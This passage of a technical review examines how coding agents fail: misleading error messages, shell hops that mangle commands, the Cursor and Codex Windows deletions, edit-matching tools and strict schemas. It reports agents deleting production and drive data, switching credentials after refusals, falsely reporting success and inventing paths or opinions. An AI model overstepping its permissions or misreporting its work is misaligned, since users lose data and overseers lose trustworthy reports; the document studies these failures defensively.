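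Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that agents fall back on unauthorized changes and deception when they fail at complex tasks. Their reports contain many examples but can't show how common this is. Users have little reason to file a safety report when an agent stops and asks, so the collection leaves out most cases in which an agent reacted well. The counts also include everything the agents did in the reported incidents, whether or not a failed step came first.

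The same selection probably explains why only one report has the label for invented paths and other imaginary parts of a user's system. In that report, an agent made up a user's home directory and tried to work with files there. Using a path that doesn't exist usually causes an error but no damage, and few people would report that as a safety failure.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how often a given task goes wrong, and that public reports lean towards severe and visible failures. Popular tools such as Claude Code dominate the collection because more people use them and report problems. Many reports don't name the model version. The study's monthly figures end in January 2026, before Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database.

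The researchers also examined a sample of 15 reports and attributed 9 failures to the model and 6 to the software around it. This split is preliminary, because the sample is too small to give a reliable ratio and public reports rarely include the record of what each program did.

### What an error message should tell the agent

An error message is often all the information an agent has about a failure. It can also mislead, as it did in the sessions that Yang and colleagues analysed, where the shell blamed the agents' own text for errors that another program had introduced. A more useful message would name what failed, give the current state of the user's data and list the responses that are allowed. For Gupta's files, with an invented user name in the path, it might have read:

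```
Not moved: the folder "C:\Users\gupta\Desktop\anuraag_xyz project" does not exist.
No files have changed.
Create the folder and check that it exists, or ask the user.
```

The first line gives the full path so the agent can compare it with the user's request. Windows' own message, "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", doesn't mention that the folder is missing, so the agent has to infer it.

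The second line helps the agent decide whether it has anything to undo or repeat. It has to be true, so if earlier commands in the same call have already run, the harness should list them.

Railway now keeps deleted volumes visible for 48 hours, but its reply to a deletion request doesn't include the date of final removal. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a customer reports that Railway confirmed several deletions but still listed the volumes. The customer concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. Railway explained that they had worked. Repeating a deletion did no harm here, but an agent that draws the same conclusion might look for a more forceful way to delete the volume. Railway could prevent this by including the removal date in its reply.

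The third line is there because an error can otherwise point an agent towards a workaround. When GNU's `rm` refuses to delete `/`, it prints the option that overrides the refusal. This is convenient for an administrator who really means it, but it also gives an agent the exact text for its next attempt. An authorization error can have a similar effect without mentioning any workaround, because using a different credential is an obvious way to make the error go away. A better refusal would rule that out:

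```
Refused: this token may not delete volume 3d2c42fb (production).
Nothing was deleted.
Do not use another token. Ask the user whether to delete this volume.
```

A hosting company may not want to send all of this, because services often keep authorization errors vague so that someone with a stolen token can't learn what exists. The harness, which runs on the user's side, could add the missing details and the list of allowed responses. If nobody is available to answer, that list could let the agent continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the refused call.

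Prisma, which makes software for working with databases, already has this kind of refusal. When a database no longer matched its expected structure, older versions warned that a reset would delete all data and offered to run it if the user typed `y`. According to Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, version 6.5 stopped offering resets, and version 6.15 refuses the most destructive commands from an agent until a person explicitly consents. This refusal works only if Prisma recognizes that an agent is running the command. Railway's interface didn't check for agents and treated the agent's request like one from any other program with a valid token.

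Prisma doesn't think a line such as "Do not use another token" is enough. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such deletions are failures of the tool, not the agent, and Prisma's answer is a system in which nobody can start the catastrophic action. The PocketOS case supports part of this argument, because the line is one more written instruction and the agent there had already broken the rule against guessing. The line may still help, since the model reads it just before writing the next call, and developers could train models to follow it. But the deletion should remain impossible, or at least reversible, even if the model ignores it.

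No published experiment seems to vary only the wording of a refusal and count how often agents stop, ask or look for a substitute. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving agents a task with a token that doesn't work, leaving a second token in an unrelated file, and comparing a bare "unauthorized" with messages that add the other lines one at a time. They would also need to count how often each message makes agents give up when they could safely have fixed the failure, for example by creating a missing folder.

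## Commands changed between the model and the program

In the incidents described so far, the shell or the hosting service received the text that the agent had written, including the Mythic Society's command, whose quotation marks were already wrong when the agent wrote it. But software can also change a correct command before it reaches the program. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues measured how often and where this happens to coding agents. Such a change breaks a property they call "intent-execution correspondence". A call has this property if the action that runs is the one its text specifies under the rules in the tool's description. If the description specifies Bash, for example, the call means whatever Bash would do with that text.

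### Five hops and four kinds of change

At each of the five hops, one program writes out the call and another parses it, splitting the text into parts and interpreting them. The table traces a one-line Python program, `python -c 'print("hi")'`, through these hops.

| Hop | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Tool serialization | The harness packs the model's arguments into structured text |
| Host wrapper | The harness adds its own text around the command and passes it to a shell |
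| Shell parse | The shell splits the text into commands and words, and expands variables |
| Process interface | The shell and the operating system hand the arguments to `python` |
| Target parser | Python reads `print("hi")` as code |

The process interface causes more trouble on Windows than on Linux. Linux gives a program its arguments as separate items, but Windows gives it one line of text, which the program has to split back into arguments. Quotation marks in that line show where an argument begins and ends. Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version that comes with Windows, doesn't escape quotation marks that are part of an argument, so the receiving program treats them as argument boundaries and removes them.

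Yang and colleagues found four ways in which a hop changes a call.

| Change | The agent writes | The program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes consumed | `print("hi")` | `print(hi)` |
| Text expanded again | `%PATH%` as plain text, in an argument to a Windows batch file | The list of folders that `PATH` holds |
| Text cut off | A command of several lines, for `cmd.exe` | The first line |
| Arguments dropped or split | `--label "" notes.txt` | `--label notes.txt` |

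In the last row, the empty label is a valid value. Once it disappears, `notes.txt` becomes the label and the command has no file to work on.

Git Bash, which lets Windows users run Bash, cuts text off differently, by ending a quoted argument after 8,186 code units (roughly that many characters). Its runtime also merges pairs of backslashes into single ones, which can change where a path points. For example, an agent writing a JSON settings file has to write the folder `C:\new` as `C:\\new`. If the runtime merges the pair, the file contains `C:\new`. The agent's command still succeeds, but the next program to read the file interprets `\n` as a line break and gets the wrong path.

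### Finding the hop without running the command

Some recorded commands delete files or send data, so researchers can't just rerun them to see what arrives. Yang and colleagues instead start the shell exactly as the harness does, but replace whatever would carry out the command with a "witness", a program that only reports what it received.

For Bash, the witness is the file named in the variable `BASH_ENV`, which a non-interactive Bash loads before it runs its command. The text the witness reports has therefore already passed through the harness's wrapper. For PowerShell, the witness parses the script without executing it. For the process interface, a stand-in program replaces `python` or `git` and lists its arguments.

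The reported text must then be compared with the original by meaning, because different texts can specify the same action. In Bash, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` are the same word. Comparing characters wrongly flagged 15 of 35 unchanged pairs in the study's test sample. Yang and colleagues therefore run both texts through the receiver's own parser and check whether they produce the same commands and arguments. The first hop that receives a different action is the "first divergence".

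When a command fails with a parse error, the method assigns the cause in three steps:

1. It parses the agent's text with execution switched off. If the text doesn't parse, the model made the mistake.
2. If the text parses, the method sends it through the witness. If it arrives changed, the path is at fault.
3. If it arrives intact but starts another interpreter, as `sh -c` does, the method places the fault in that nested interpreter.

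The researchers tested the localization by injecting known faults into a path that otherwise delivered everything correctly. Of 168 injections, 30 changed what the program received. The method identified the correct hop for all 30 and reported no change for the other 138.

### How often commands changed

The main data set contains 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions. Six developers at one company ran them on Windows over 11 weeks, using Claude Code and Codex. Most of these calls were too simple to be at risk, so the study's percentages are out of the 11,982 "exposed" calls. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a pair of backslashes, a block of embedded multi-line text or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call is exposed if it passes another program a fixed argument that is empty or contains a space, a quotation mark or a backslash.

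| Calls | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed calls through Claude Code's Bash tool | 902 of 7,491 | 12.0% |
| Exposed calls through PowerShell | 297 of 4,491 | 6.6% |
| All exposed calls | 1,199 of 11,982 | 10.0% |
| All shell calls | 1,199 of 47,828 | 2.5% |

Bash calls with a pair of backslashes changed 67.0% of the time, and every Bash call of at least 8,000 characters changed. At least one call changed in 65 of the 199 sessions that contained an exposed call.

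Merged backslashes usually caused silent failures. Of the 663 affected calls that ran before the developers installed a repair, 535 (80.7%) carried out the wrong action with no error flag and no message about parsing or quoting. The wrong action may be minor, such as a search that matches the wrong lines. Cut-off commands are easier to notice because half a command rarely parses. They account for 253 of the 306 parse errors that agents received for commands they had written correctly. Wrapper length varies between sessions, so the same command can work in one session and fail in another. In 231 of the 306 cases, the command would have arrived intact with the shortest wrapper that Claude Code generates.

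These rates may not apply to other teams. In Windows sessions from two developers outside the company, only 7 of 657 exposed calls (about 1%) changed, although the kinds of change were the same. On Linux, harnesses that pass the command to Bash as an argument changed none of the 161,214 Codex calls from those two developers or the 4,012 calls from nine others. Linux commands did change in harnesses that handle the text first. Terminus-2, for instance, types each command into an interactive Bash, which treats a tab as a request to complete a word and an exclamation mark as a reference to an earlier command. In public runs of Terminus-2 and a related agent, 186 of 245 batches of keystrokes containing either character changed.

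All ten harnesses in the study changed some call on at least one platform. So did 10 of 22 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to a model. When asked to write a file called `a:b` on Windows, one of these servers put the text in a hidden data stream attached to the file `a` and reported success.

### Blaming the model

Developers often use a language model as a judge to read the record of a failed run and identify what went wrong. Yang and colleagues tested a published set of these judges on 102 failed calls that two people had labeled by hand. The two people attributed 56 of the failures to the path between the model and the program. A judge that read the whole record at once attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the model. A second judge, which went through the record step by step, correctly attributed 29 of the 56 failures to the path, but also wrongly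 attributed 20 of the other 46 to it. The witness method correctly identified 54 of the 56 and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path.

The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an old model by late 2026. A newer model might recognize typical symptoms, such as a missing quotation mark, but it would still have to guess what each hop received.

The agent has the same problem when it reads the error. In one test, 15 models had to repair a program and run its test file, `test_app (v2) & more.py`. The 13 models that the researchers reached through an online service all correctly put the name in quotation marks for PowerShell. The way the harness started PowerShell removed the marks, so PowerShell reported an error about the `&`. The same 13 models also had to make a Git commit, a saved version of the code, with quotation marks in its description. All wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs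 saved the intended description, and in 19 the agent reported success anyway.

#### Effects on benchmark scores

Yang and colleagues also built a benchmark, IEC-Bench, from the changes they had observed. It includes 67 pairs of tasks that need the same tool calls and differ in one piece of text, which is harmless in one version and triggers a change on some paths in the other. Four models attempted the tasks over six paths. When the models had only a shell and the harness appended each command to PowerShell's command line, they passed 4 to 11 of the 67 risky versions. On a path that changes nothing, they passed 38 to 46.

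The path could also change which model scored higher. Another part of the benchmark contains 135 chains of dependent calls. Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more chains than Hermes-3 when arguments were sent directly as structured data, but 2 fewer on one PowerShell path and 3 fewer on the other.

Two months earlier, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had tested a single hop on its own in *QuoteBench*. They asked models for one Bash command for each of 56 tasks and ran every reply twice, once directly and once through an extra layer of double quotes, as happens when an agent sends a command to another machine. The extra layer lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points in all eight model configurations. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed runs returned exit status 0, so a harness that relies on exit status would have counted them as successes.

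Warning the model in the prompt helped in one study but not in the other. When Li and colleagues added one sentence about the extra layer, six of the eight configurations regained 30.4 to 60.7 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's original replies passed 94.6% of the tasks directly and 30.4% through the extra layer, while the replies it wrote after the warning passed 91.1% through that layer. Yang and colleagues tried a similar warning with three older open models, and it made little difference or did harm. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 50 passed pairs to 36 on one path, partly because it began joining commands with `&&`, which PowerShell 5.1 doesn't accept.

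Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent can't correct for changes made to its commands before they reach the program. That is too strong for recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol could adapt, but only because the prompt described exactly the layer that made the changes. Li and colleagues examined six public agent systems and found later layers that the tool's description doesn't cover, so a model that has only the description can't allow for them.

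### INTACT: repair the hop or refuse the call

The alternative is to correct the path in the harness. INTACT, the repair tool by Yang and colleagues, intercepts each call before it reaches the host wrapper and sends it in a form that the faulty hop won't parse. Adding more quotation marks would only move the problem to the next parser. When the researchers requoted every argument, they restored 3 of the 30 calls that their injected faults had changed.

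The researchers measure once, with witnesses, which hops change calls under a given harness. INTACT then chooses the form to match:

| Where the change happens | What INTACT does |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's wrapper for Bash | Saves the command in a file and has Bash load the file |
| PowerShell reads a command appended to its own command line | Encodes the whole script in characters that need no quotation marks |
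| PowerShell passes arguments to another program | Adds the escapes that the program will remove, so `print("hi")` becomes `print(\"hi\")` |
| `cmd.exe` receives several lines | Refuses the call |

Some paths need two of these repairs. When a harness appends the command to PowerShell's command line, quotation marks disappear first there and then at the process interface, and the first loss hides the second. Of the 69 benchmark failures that this path caused, repairing only the first loss fixed 31. The other 38 cases passed only after INTACT repaired both.

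INTACT fails closed when it has no way to pass the text through. The refused call returns what did not run, why, and which hop was responsible. An agent that learns that `cmd.exe` can't take several lines can safely put them in a file and run that instead. Without the refusal, Qwen Code's `cmd.exe` path ran 30 of 31 multi-line commands as an empty program and reported success.

Refusals were rare outside `cmd.exe`. In the tests on Qwen Code's path, INTACT refused 54 calls, and the number of changed calls fell from 41 to zero. In the fault-injection test, it restored 17 of the 30 changed calls and refused the other 13, whose fault was in the target program's own parser. The researchers computed its output for 47,119 calls recorded in the working sessions, and it refused none of them.

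To measure recovery, the researchers replayed failed benchmark runs with every action held fixed and only the named hops repaired. Of 173 failures that included a changed call, 137 (79.2%) then passed. None of the 187 control failures, which had no changed call, passed on replay. Among the 36 runs that still failed, the agent had given up after a misleading error in 12, and another 22 failed at an action that no hop had changed. Yang and colleagues tested their own tool on faults they had already observed, so 79.2% is probably a favorable figure for INTACT. The control result is less open to doubt, since some of the 187 would have passed if replaying simply made the tasks easier.

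During the last three weeks of the company sessions, INTACT ran inside Claude Code. It rerouted 3,577 calls, of which 227 would otherwise have changed, and added a median of 4 milliseconds to each. When a call is rerouted, Bash receives an instruction to load a file instead of the command the agent wrote. Yang and colleagues therefore specify that the harness must apply its permission rules to the original call, because a rule that blocks `rm -rf` would be useless if applied to the name of a temporary file.

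### The Cursor deletions on Windows

Users of Cursor, the coding agent in the PocketOS case, reported a series of Windows deletions in 2026 in which a command named one folder and erased much of a drive. Yang and colleagues did not analyse these cases. The commands have the same form, shown here with a shorter path:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\work\tmp\""
```

`cmd /c` runs a command in `cmd.exe`, the older Windows shell. `rmdir /s` deletes a folder and everything in it, and `/q` skips the confirmation. The backslashes before the inner quotation marks are meant to mark those quotation marks as part of the text. Backslashes do this in Bash, but PowerShell uses the backtick instead.

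Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, explains a Reddit user's loss by this difference. The explanation works like this for the command above:

1. PowerShell treats the first backslash as an ordinary character, so the quotation mark after it ends the string. The string is `rmdir /s /q \`.
2. PowerShell passes the rest, `D:\work\tmp\`, as a separate argument.
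3. `cmd.exe` puts the pieces together as `rmdir /s /q \ D:\work\tmp\`, which lists two folders to delete.
4. The first is `\`. Microsoft's reference page for the command specifies that a path beginning with a backslash starts at the root directory, whatever the current directory is.

In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* (2026), a user describes asking Cursor on 15 June to move a project folder to another drive. The move worked, but the agent then tried to delete the empty folder left behind, and about 200 GB disappeared from drive C. The user, who had to reinstall Windows, recovered the command and its output from Cursor's database. The user blames the way `cmd.exe` strips the outer quotation marks, but the output fits Herter's explanation better because it lists paths such as `\PROGRA~1\CMAKE_~1`, with no drive letter, as `rmdir` would if its target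 were `\`. The same call uses a semicolon to separate commands, which is PowerShell syntax.

A second well-documented case dates from 28 July. Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell* reports that a sub-agent tried to remove a temporary folder after converting some files. Windows' log of file changes recorded about 210,000 deletions on drive D in some 40 seconds. The temporary folder survived because the shell was working in it. Because the folder still existed, the agent treated the run as a failed cleanup, although the error output listed `\Program Files\cursor` and `\System Volume Information`.

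Aleksey_Nm thinks the deletion spread partly because the shell was working inside the folder, and suggests moving to a parent folder first. According to Microsoft's description of `\`, that wouldn't have helped. His scripts for blocking similar commands also reject any deletion whose path has a backslash just before the closing quotation mark, which does catch the fault.

Most of the users had asked for something harmless. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* (2026), the request was the single word "sync", and a company's Windows server lost about 250 GB. The user in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything* wanted a copy of a Git repository. In *Agent wiped D: drive instead of deleting one folder*, the user did ask the agent to delete files. The first attempt failed because a program was still using the files, so the agent switched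 to `rmdir` through `cmd`, and the user lost about 80 GB.

Cursor's staff confirmed the general diagnosis in several of these threads. They attributed the losses to PowerShell and `cmd.exe` interpreting quotation marks differently, which reduces the path to the root of the drive. They called this a known problem on Windows and gave no date for a fix. They also agreed with a commenter in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* that a person reviewing the command is unlikely to notice the problem, because the path looks correct.

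Codex may have the same fault as Cursor. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user reports that a command of the same form, meant to delete a small test folder, emptied the whole workspace. The user suspected that the path was lost and `rmdir` used the current folder instead. A command to delete `\` could also have emptied only the workspace if Codex's sandbox had blocked writes outside it, but the post doesn't mention a sandbox. OpenAI staff passed the report on for investigation without confirming a cause.

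Whether these commands count as altered depends on which shell the tool's description specified. If it specified PowerShell, the model wrote the quotation marks incorrectly, and Yang and colleagues would classify the failure as the model's. If it specified Bash, the command was correct and the harness sent it to the wrong shell.

INTACT would not have prevented the deletions in the first case. It preserves PowerShell's interpretation of the agent's text, which here includes `\` as a folder to delete. The study's witness would be more useful, because PowerShell can parse a command without running it. A harness could parse each command first, find that the string meant for `cmd.exe` ends in a lone backslash, and refuse to run it. It could also tell the agent to avoid the second shell. Herter and the Codex user recommend PowerShell's own deletion command, as in `Remove-Item -LiteralPath "D:\work\tmp"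 -Recurse`, which needs no inner quotation marks.

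## Tools that refuse missing, ambiguous or invalid arguments

A command that reaches its program intact can still edit the wrong lines of a file or delete the wrong folder. A tool can catch some of these errors by checking its arguments before it acts. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi tested this on file edits and shell commands. He specified the correct result of each action before running it, so he could count silent failures directly.

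### How an edit finds its place

An agent that changes part of a file has to tell the edit tool where the change goes. It can give a location, such as a line number or a function's name, or it can quote the text it wants to replace. Suppose the agent has read these lines and wants to raise the discount to 0.2:

```
10  def member_price(p):
11      discount = 0.1
12      return p * (1 - discount)
```

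Before the edit arrives, the user adds a line at the top of the file, and everything below moves down by one.

| The agent's edit | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| Replace line 11 with `discount = 0.2` | Overwrites `def member_price(p):`, which is now on line 11, and reports success |
| Replace the text `discount = 0.1` with `discount = 0.2` | Finds the text on line 12 and changes it |
| The same text, but the user has also changed 0.1 to 0.3 | Finds nothing and returns an error |

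When an agent quotes the text it believes is in a file, the tool can compare the quote with the file's contents. A line number doesn't allow this check, because line 11 exists in any file with at least 11 lines, whatever that line contains.

Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, wrote each edit in several formats, and then changed the files' indentation or added and removed lines above the target. The table shows results for the changed files, except in the last row, which is for unchanged ones.

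| How the tool finds the place | Correct edits | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, accepting similar text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which quotes the lines around a change | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Function name (unchanged files) | 87.3% | 12.7% |

The 99.1% figure is for files that had shifted by one line. A rate that high is nearly inevitable, because a tool that edits by line number will hit the wrong lines once they have moved. The experiment doesn't show how often files shift in real work, but an agent can cause a shift itself. If it adds a line near the top of a file, its next edit further down will be off by one line unless it reads the file again.

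A harness could also record the version of the file that the agent read and refuse an edit if the file has changed since. A Codex user proposed this after the agent overwrote their changes. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried the idea and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". The report is one of 255 that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected from four agent projects in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*.

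Function names, unlike line numbers, failed because they were ambiguous. Python programs often have several functions with the same name, such as the `__init__` function that sets up each class, and the tool sometimes changed the wrong one. This failure is easier to prevent than the one with line numbers because a tool can count the functions that share a name and refuse if there is more than one.

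### Refusing several matches

Quoted text can also occur more than once in a file, in which case quoting protects the file only if the tool rejects the edit instead of picking a match. In Althoubi's tests, taking the first match misplaced 2.0% of exact-text edits and 2.3% of edits that ignored spacing.

Search text that matches several places in a file is common enough to matter. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), a study of edit formats, converted 97 known correct edits into search-and-replace form without using a model. Eleven did not reproduce the intended file, all because the search text appeared several times. Unified diffs avoided this because they also include line numbers, but they were about 43% longer. When a tool refuses an ambiguous edit, the agent can usually fix it by quoting another line or two of the surrounding code.

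Some harnesses instead accept looser matches. The edit tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* tries nine matching methods in turn and stops at the first that succeeds. One looks for the first and last lines of the quoted block. If several places qualify, the text in between needs a similarity of only 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical. Loose matching avoids many failed edits, since models often get spacing slightly wrong. But it becomes much riskier when one edit changes several places, because each piece then has less text to match. In Althoubi's test of such edits, silent failures rose from 2.3% to 39.3%, and the tool never refused.

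An agent that doesn't know how to respond to a refusal can waste money repeating the same call. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes an agent that ran a failing text replacement 183 times on one file, until it reached its cost limit. Chen and colleagues found a similar loop in Gemini CLI, where the tool kept reporting "0 occurrences" of the text. That message is accurate, but it doesn't show what the file contains instead. A tool can show the closest passage, with its line numbers, and leave the agent to quote it correctly. The harness can also stop the agent after a few identical refusals and ask the user.

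### Robust-Apply

Althoubi's own edit tool, Robust-Apply, accepts inexact matches only when one candidate is clearly the best. It works as follows:

1. If the quoted text is shorter than a minimum size, which he set at 2 (presumably lines), refuse.
2. Look for an exact match, then for a match that ignores spacing. If exactly one place matches, apply the edit there.
3. Otherwise, score the candidates by similarity and take the two highest scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂.
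4. Apply the edit at the best candidate only if *s*₁ ≥ 0.90 and *s*₁ − *s*₂ ≥ 0.20.
5. In all other cases, refuse.

The minimum size guards against accidental matches. If the user in the earlier example had changed the discount to 0.15, `discount = 0.1` would still have matched the start of `discount = 0.15`, and the edit would have produced 0.25. Quoting the next line as well prevents this, because the quoted text then has a line break after 0.1 where the file has a 5.

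The margin in step 4 keeps the tool from choosing between near-duplicates. If the best candidate scores 0.93 and the next scores 0.40, the tool applies the edit. If they score 0.96 and 0.91, it refuses, even though the best score is higher. Two identical passages both score 1, so the margin is zero and the tool refuses that edit too.

Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials. The error occurred because `patch`, the standard Unix program that writes the change, was allowed to tolerate some mismatched context and applied a change in a shifted position. Removing that tolerance removes the error. Silent errors stayed at or below 0.05% with minimum scores from 0.85 to 0.95 and margins from 0.10 to 0.30, so the result doesn't depend on finely tuned thresholds.

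Strict matching succeeds less often than loose matching, with the rates reported earlier at 51% and 98% on changed files. Nobody has measured how much of that gap an agent would recover by rereading the file and trying again. Althoubi's test of real model output covered only 9 edits and 42 commands from a Claude model, all of them valid.

### Checking a command's form

For shell commands, Althoubi used three checks that run before the command does:

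- **Syntax:** `bash -n` parses the command without running it.
- **Program:** `which` looks for the program on the computer.
- **Flags:** the checker compares each option with a list taken from the program's help text and manual.

The test set had 1,986 valid commands from tldr, a public collection of command examples, and 1,986 commands with each of four faults.

| Fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Program doesn't exist | 100% |
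| Broken syntax | 100% |
| Invalid long option, such as `--colr` | 91.6% |
| Invalid short option, such as `-Q` | 91.6% |
| All faults together | 95.8% |

The checker missed some invalid options because it couldn't extract a list of options for about 9% of programs, and it allows a command when it has no list. It also wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid commands, always because its list was incomplete.

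The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms, but both results depend heavily on the design of the test. Half of the faults were of the two kinds these checks detect, but that proportion may differ in agents' real mistakes. The same tools, `bash -n` and `which`, were also used to confirm that those commands were faulty, so the checks were almost certain to catch them. In daily use, the checks have gaps. For example, `which` doesn't recognize functions or aliases that the user has defined in the shell.

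Althoubi recommends that a failed syntax or program check block the command and that a failed flag check only produce a warning. He also suggests not checking options with several letters after one dash, such as `-xzf`, because it is hard to tell from the help text whether `-xzf` is one option or three. That reduced false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more faults, but the test set contained no faulty options of that form. The checks take about 2.5 milliseconds per command once the checker has read the program's help text.

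#### The Steam deletion

The line that deleted Steam users' files is a good test for these checks, although Althoubi didn't include it:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The line passes all three checks because it parses, `rm` exists, and `-r` and `-f` are valid options. A checker that misread `-rf` as a single unknown option would block the line, but it would also block every other `rm -rf`. None of the checks tests the value of `STEAMROOT`. They would also have allowed `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, the command that deleted Matt Shumer's home directory.

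Checking that a command is well formed mostly catches commands that would have failed anyway. If a program doesn't exist, the shell reports an error and does no harm. Checking first still helps when a call contains several commands, because it can stop the whole call before any of them run. But silent failures come from commands that run without an error, and the commands that caused the deletions were well formed.

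Althoubi presents the edit and command checks as two instances of one method, but only the edit check resolves its target. It opens the file and compares the quoted text with the contents, whereas the command check never determines which files `rm` would delete. He acknowledges that the command check can't catch a valid command with a harmful effect, and suggests that file tools confirm that a path exists and is writable. That wouldn't have been enough for an empty `STEAMROOT`, because `/` exists.

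He also advises against arguments that contain nothing to compare, such as opaque identifiers. The PocketOS deletion used one, a volume identifier. If Railway's interface had required the agent to name the environments it expected the deletion to affect, the agent would presumably have written "staging", and Railway could have refused because the volume held production data.

### What strict schemas guarantee

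A tool with named arguments can rule out some errors while the model is still writing the call. Developers describe the arguments in JSON Schema, a notation for specifying which fields structured text must have and the type of each. If the developer sets `strict: true`, the model provider enforces the schema as the model writes, excluding any token (a small unit of text) that would break it.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a number of passengers. Without strict mode the model might write "two", but with it the field always contains a number such as 2. Strict mode also guarantees that the model names a tool that exists. Anthropic says developers have "no need to validate and retry tool calls". That is true of types, but if the user never said how many people were travelling, 2 and 5 both fit the schema. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language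 Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) includes calls that fully satisfied the schema but were still wrong, such as one that used a permitted option instead of the expected one.

A model can also invent a value for a required field. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* requires developers to mark every field as required, and the model returns a value for each. OpenAI warns that this can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a weather tool that requires a location. If a user asks only "What's the weather?", Claude Sonnet in particular might fill in "New York, NY", while Claude Opus is much more likely to ask for the location. Separate benchmarks measure whether models ask for missing information.

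In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how much the form contributes. He gave 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked what people thought of it. The only honest answer was that the post didn't provide enough information to tell. The table shows how often the models made up an answer instead.

| Model | In prose | In a form with an "insufficient evidence" option | In a form with required fields only |
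|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65% to 100% | 60% to 100% | 100% |

Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose. GPT-5.5 changed most. In prose, it almost always admitted that it had no replies to base an opinion on, but with required fields it invented an opinion in all 40 trials. Instructing models not to infer opinions made no difference for GPT-5.5 or for three of the five others that Usman tested this way.

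The type of field mattered too. In a second task, about an untranscribed support call, GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from a fixed list in 20 of 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. A similar answer could cause problems in a tool call, because a path is also a text field, and a tool that creates files would accept "no path available" as a name.

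These rates may not apply to file paths. The inputs were artificial, the tasks involved extracting information rather than running tools, and Sonnet invented the crowd's opinions but never the customer's words. The larger models also received the schema only as an instruction, which wasn't strictly enforced. In ordinary tool use, a model can also skip the call and ask the user, unless developers set `tool_choice` to require a tool call.

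#### A schema with a way to decline

The following schema lets the model report that it doesn't know the path. It is an illustration that follows OpenAI's rules for strict mode.

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "target": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["resolved"]},
            "path":   {"type": "string", "pattern": "^/.+"}
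          },
          "required": ["status", "path"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status":  {"type": "string", "enum": ["unresolved"]},
            "missing": {"type": "string"}
          },
          "required": ["status", "missing"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
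  },
  "required": ["target"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model has to fill `target` with either a path or a description of what is missing, such as "the user did not name the folder". If the harness receives "unresolved", it runs nothing and passes the description to the user. The choice is inside `target` because OpenAI doesn't allow alternatives at the top level of a schema. The `pattern` line requires a slash and at least one more character, which excludes an empty path and a bare `/`. It still allows `/home`, so the tool also has to check the path.

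OpenAI also suggests telling the model to return empty parameters when the input doesn't fit. That is reasonable for extracting data from a document, but an empty path caused the Steam deletion. Returning "unresolved" is safer because no program will treat it as a folder.

An option to decline helps only if the model uses it, and the open-weight models in the table mostly did not. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) found a related problem in small models that had to pick a tool from a list or answer "None". Restricting their output to the tool names and "None" made them pick the right tool more often. But it made them worse at declining in four of six test conditions, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and did not make them better in any.

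Removing the argument is simpler where possible. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers not to make the model fill in values that their code already has. If a customer has selected an order, the code should supply the order number, and the refund tool should not take it as an argument. A harness that creates the agent's temporary folder can offer a `delete_session_temp` tool that takes no path.

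### Unknown tools and arguments

Without strict mode, a model may call a tool that doesn't exist or use an argument the tool doesn't have. Chen and colleagues found 11 such cases among 255 bug reports from Codex, Gemini CLI and the agent-building toolkits LangChain and CrewAI. Six ended in a crash, three showed the user a raw error message, one led to endless retries, one left the agent hanging, and none failed silently.

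The harness has a complete list of its tools and their arguments, so it can detect an unknown name with certainty. These projects usually fixed the problem by checking the name against that list. LangChain, for instance, now raises a clear exception when a model calls a nonexistent tool. When an agent is in the middle of a task, returning the error to the model with the valid names is better still, because the model can then correct the call.

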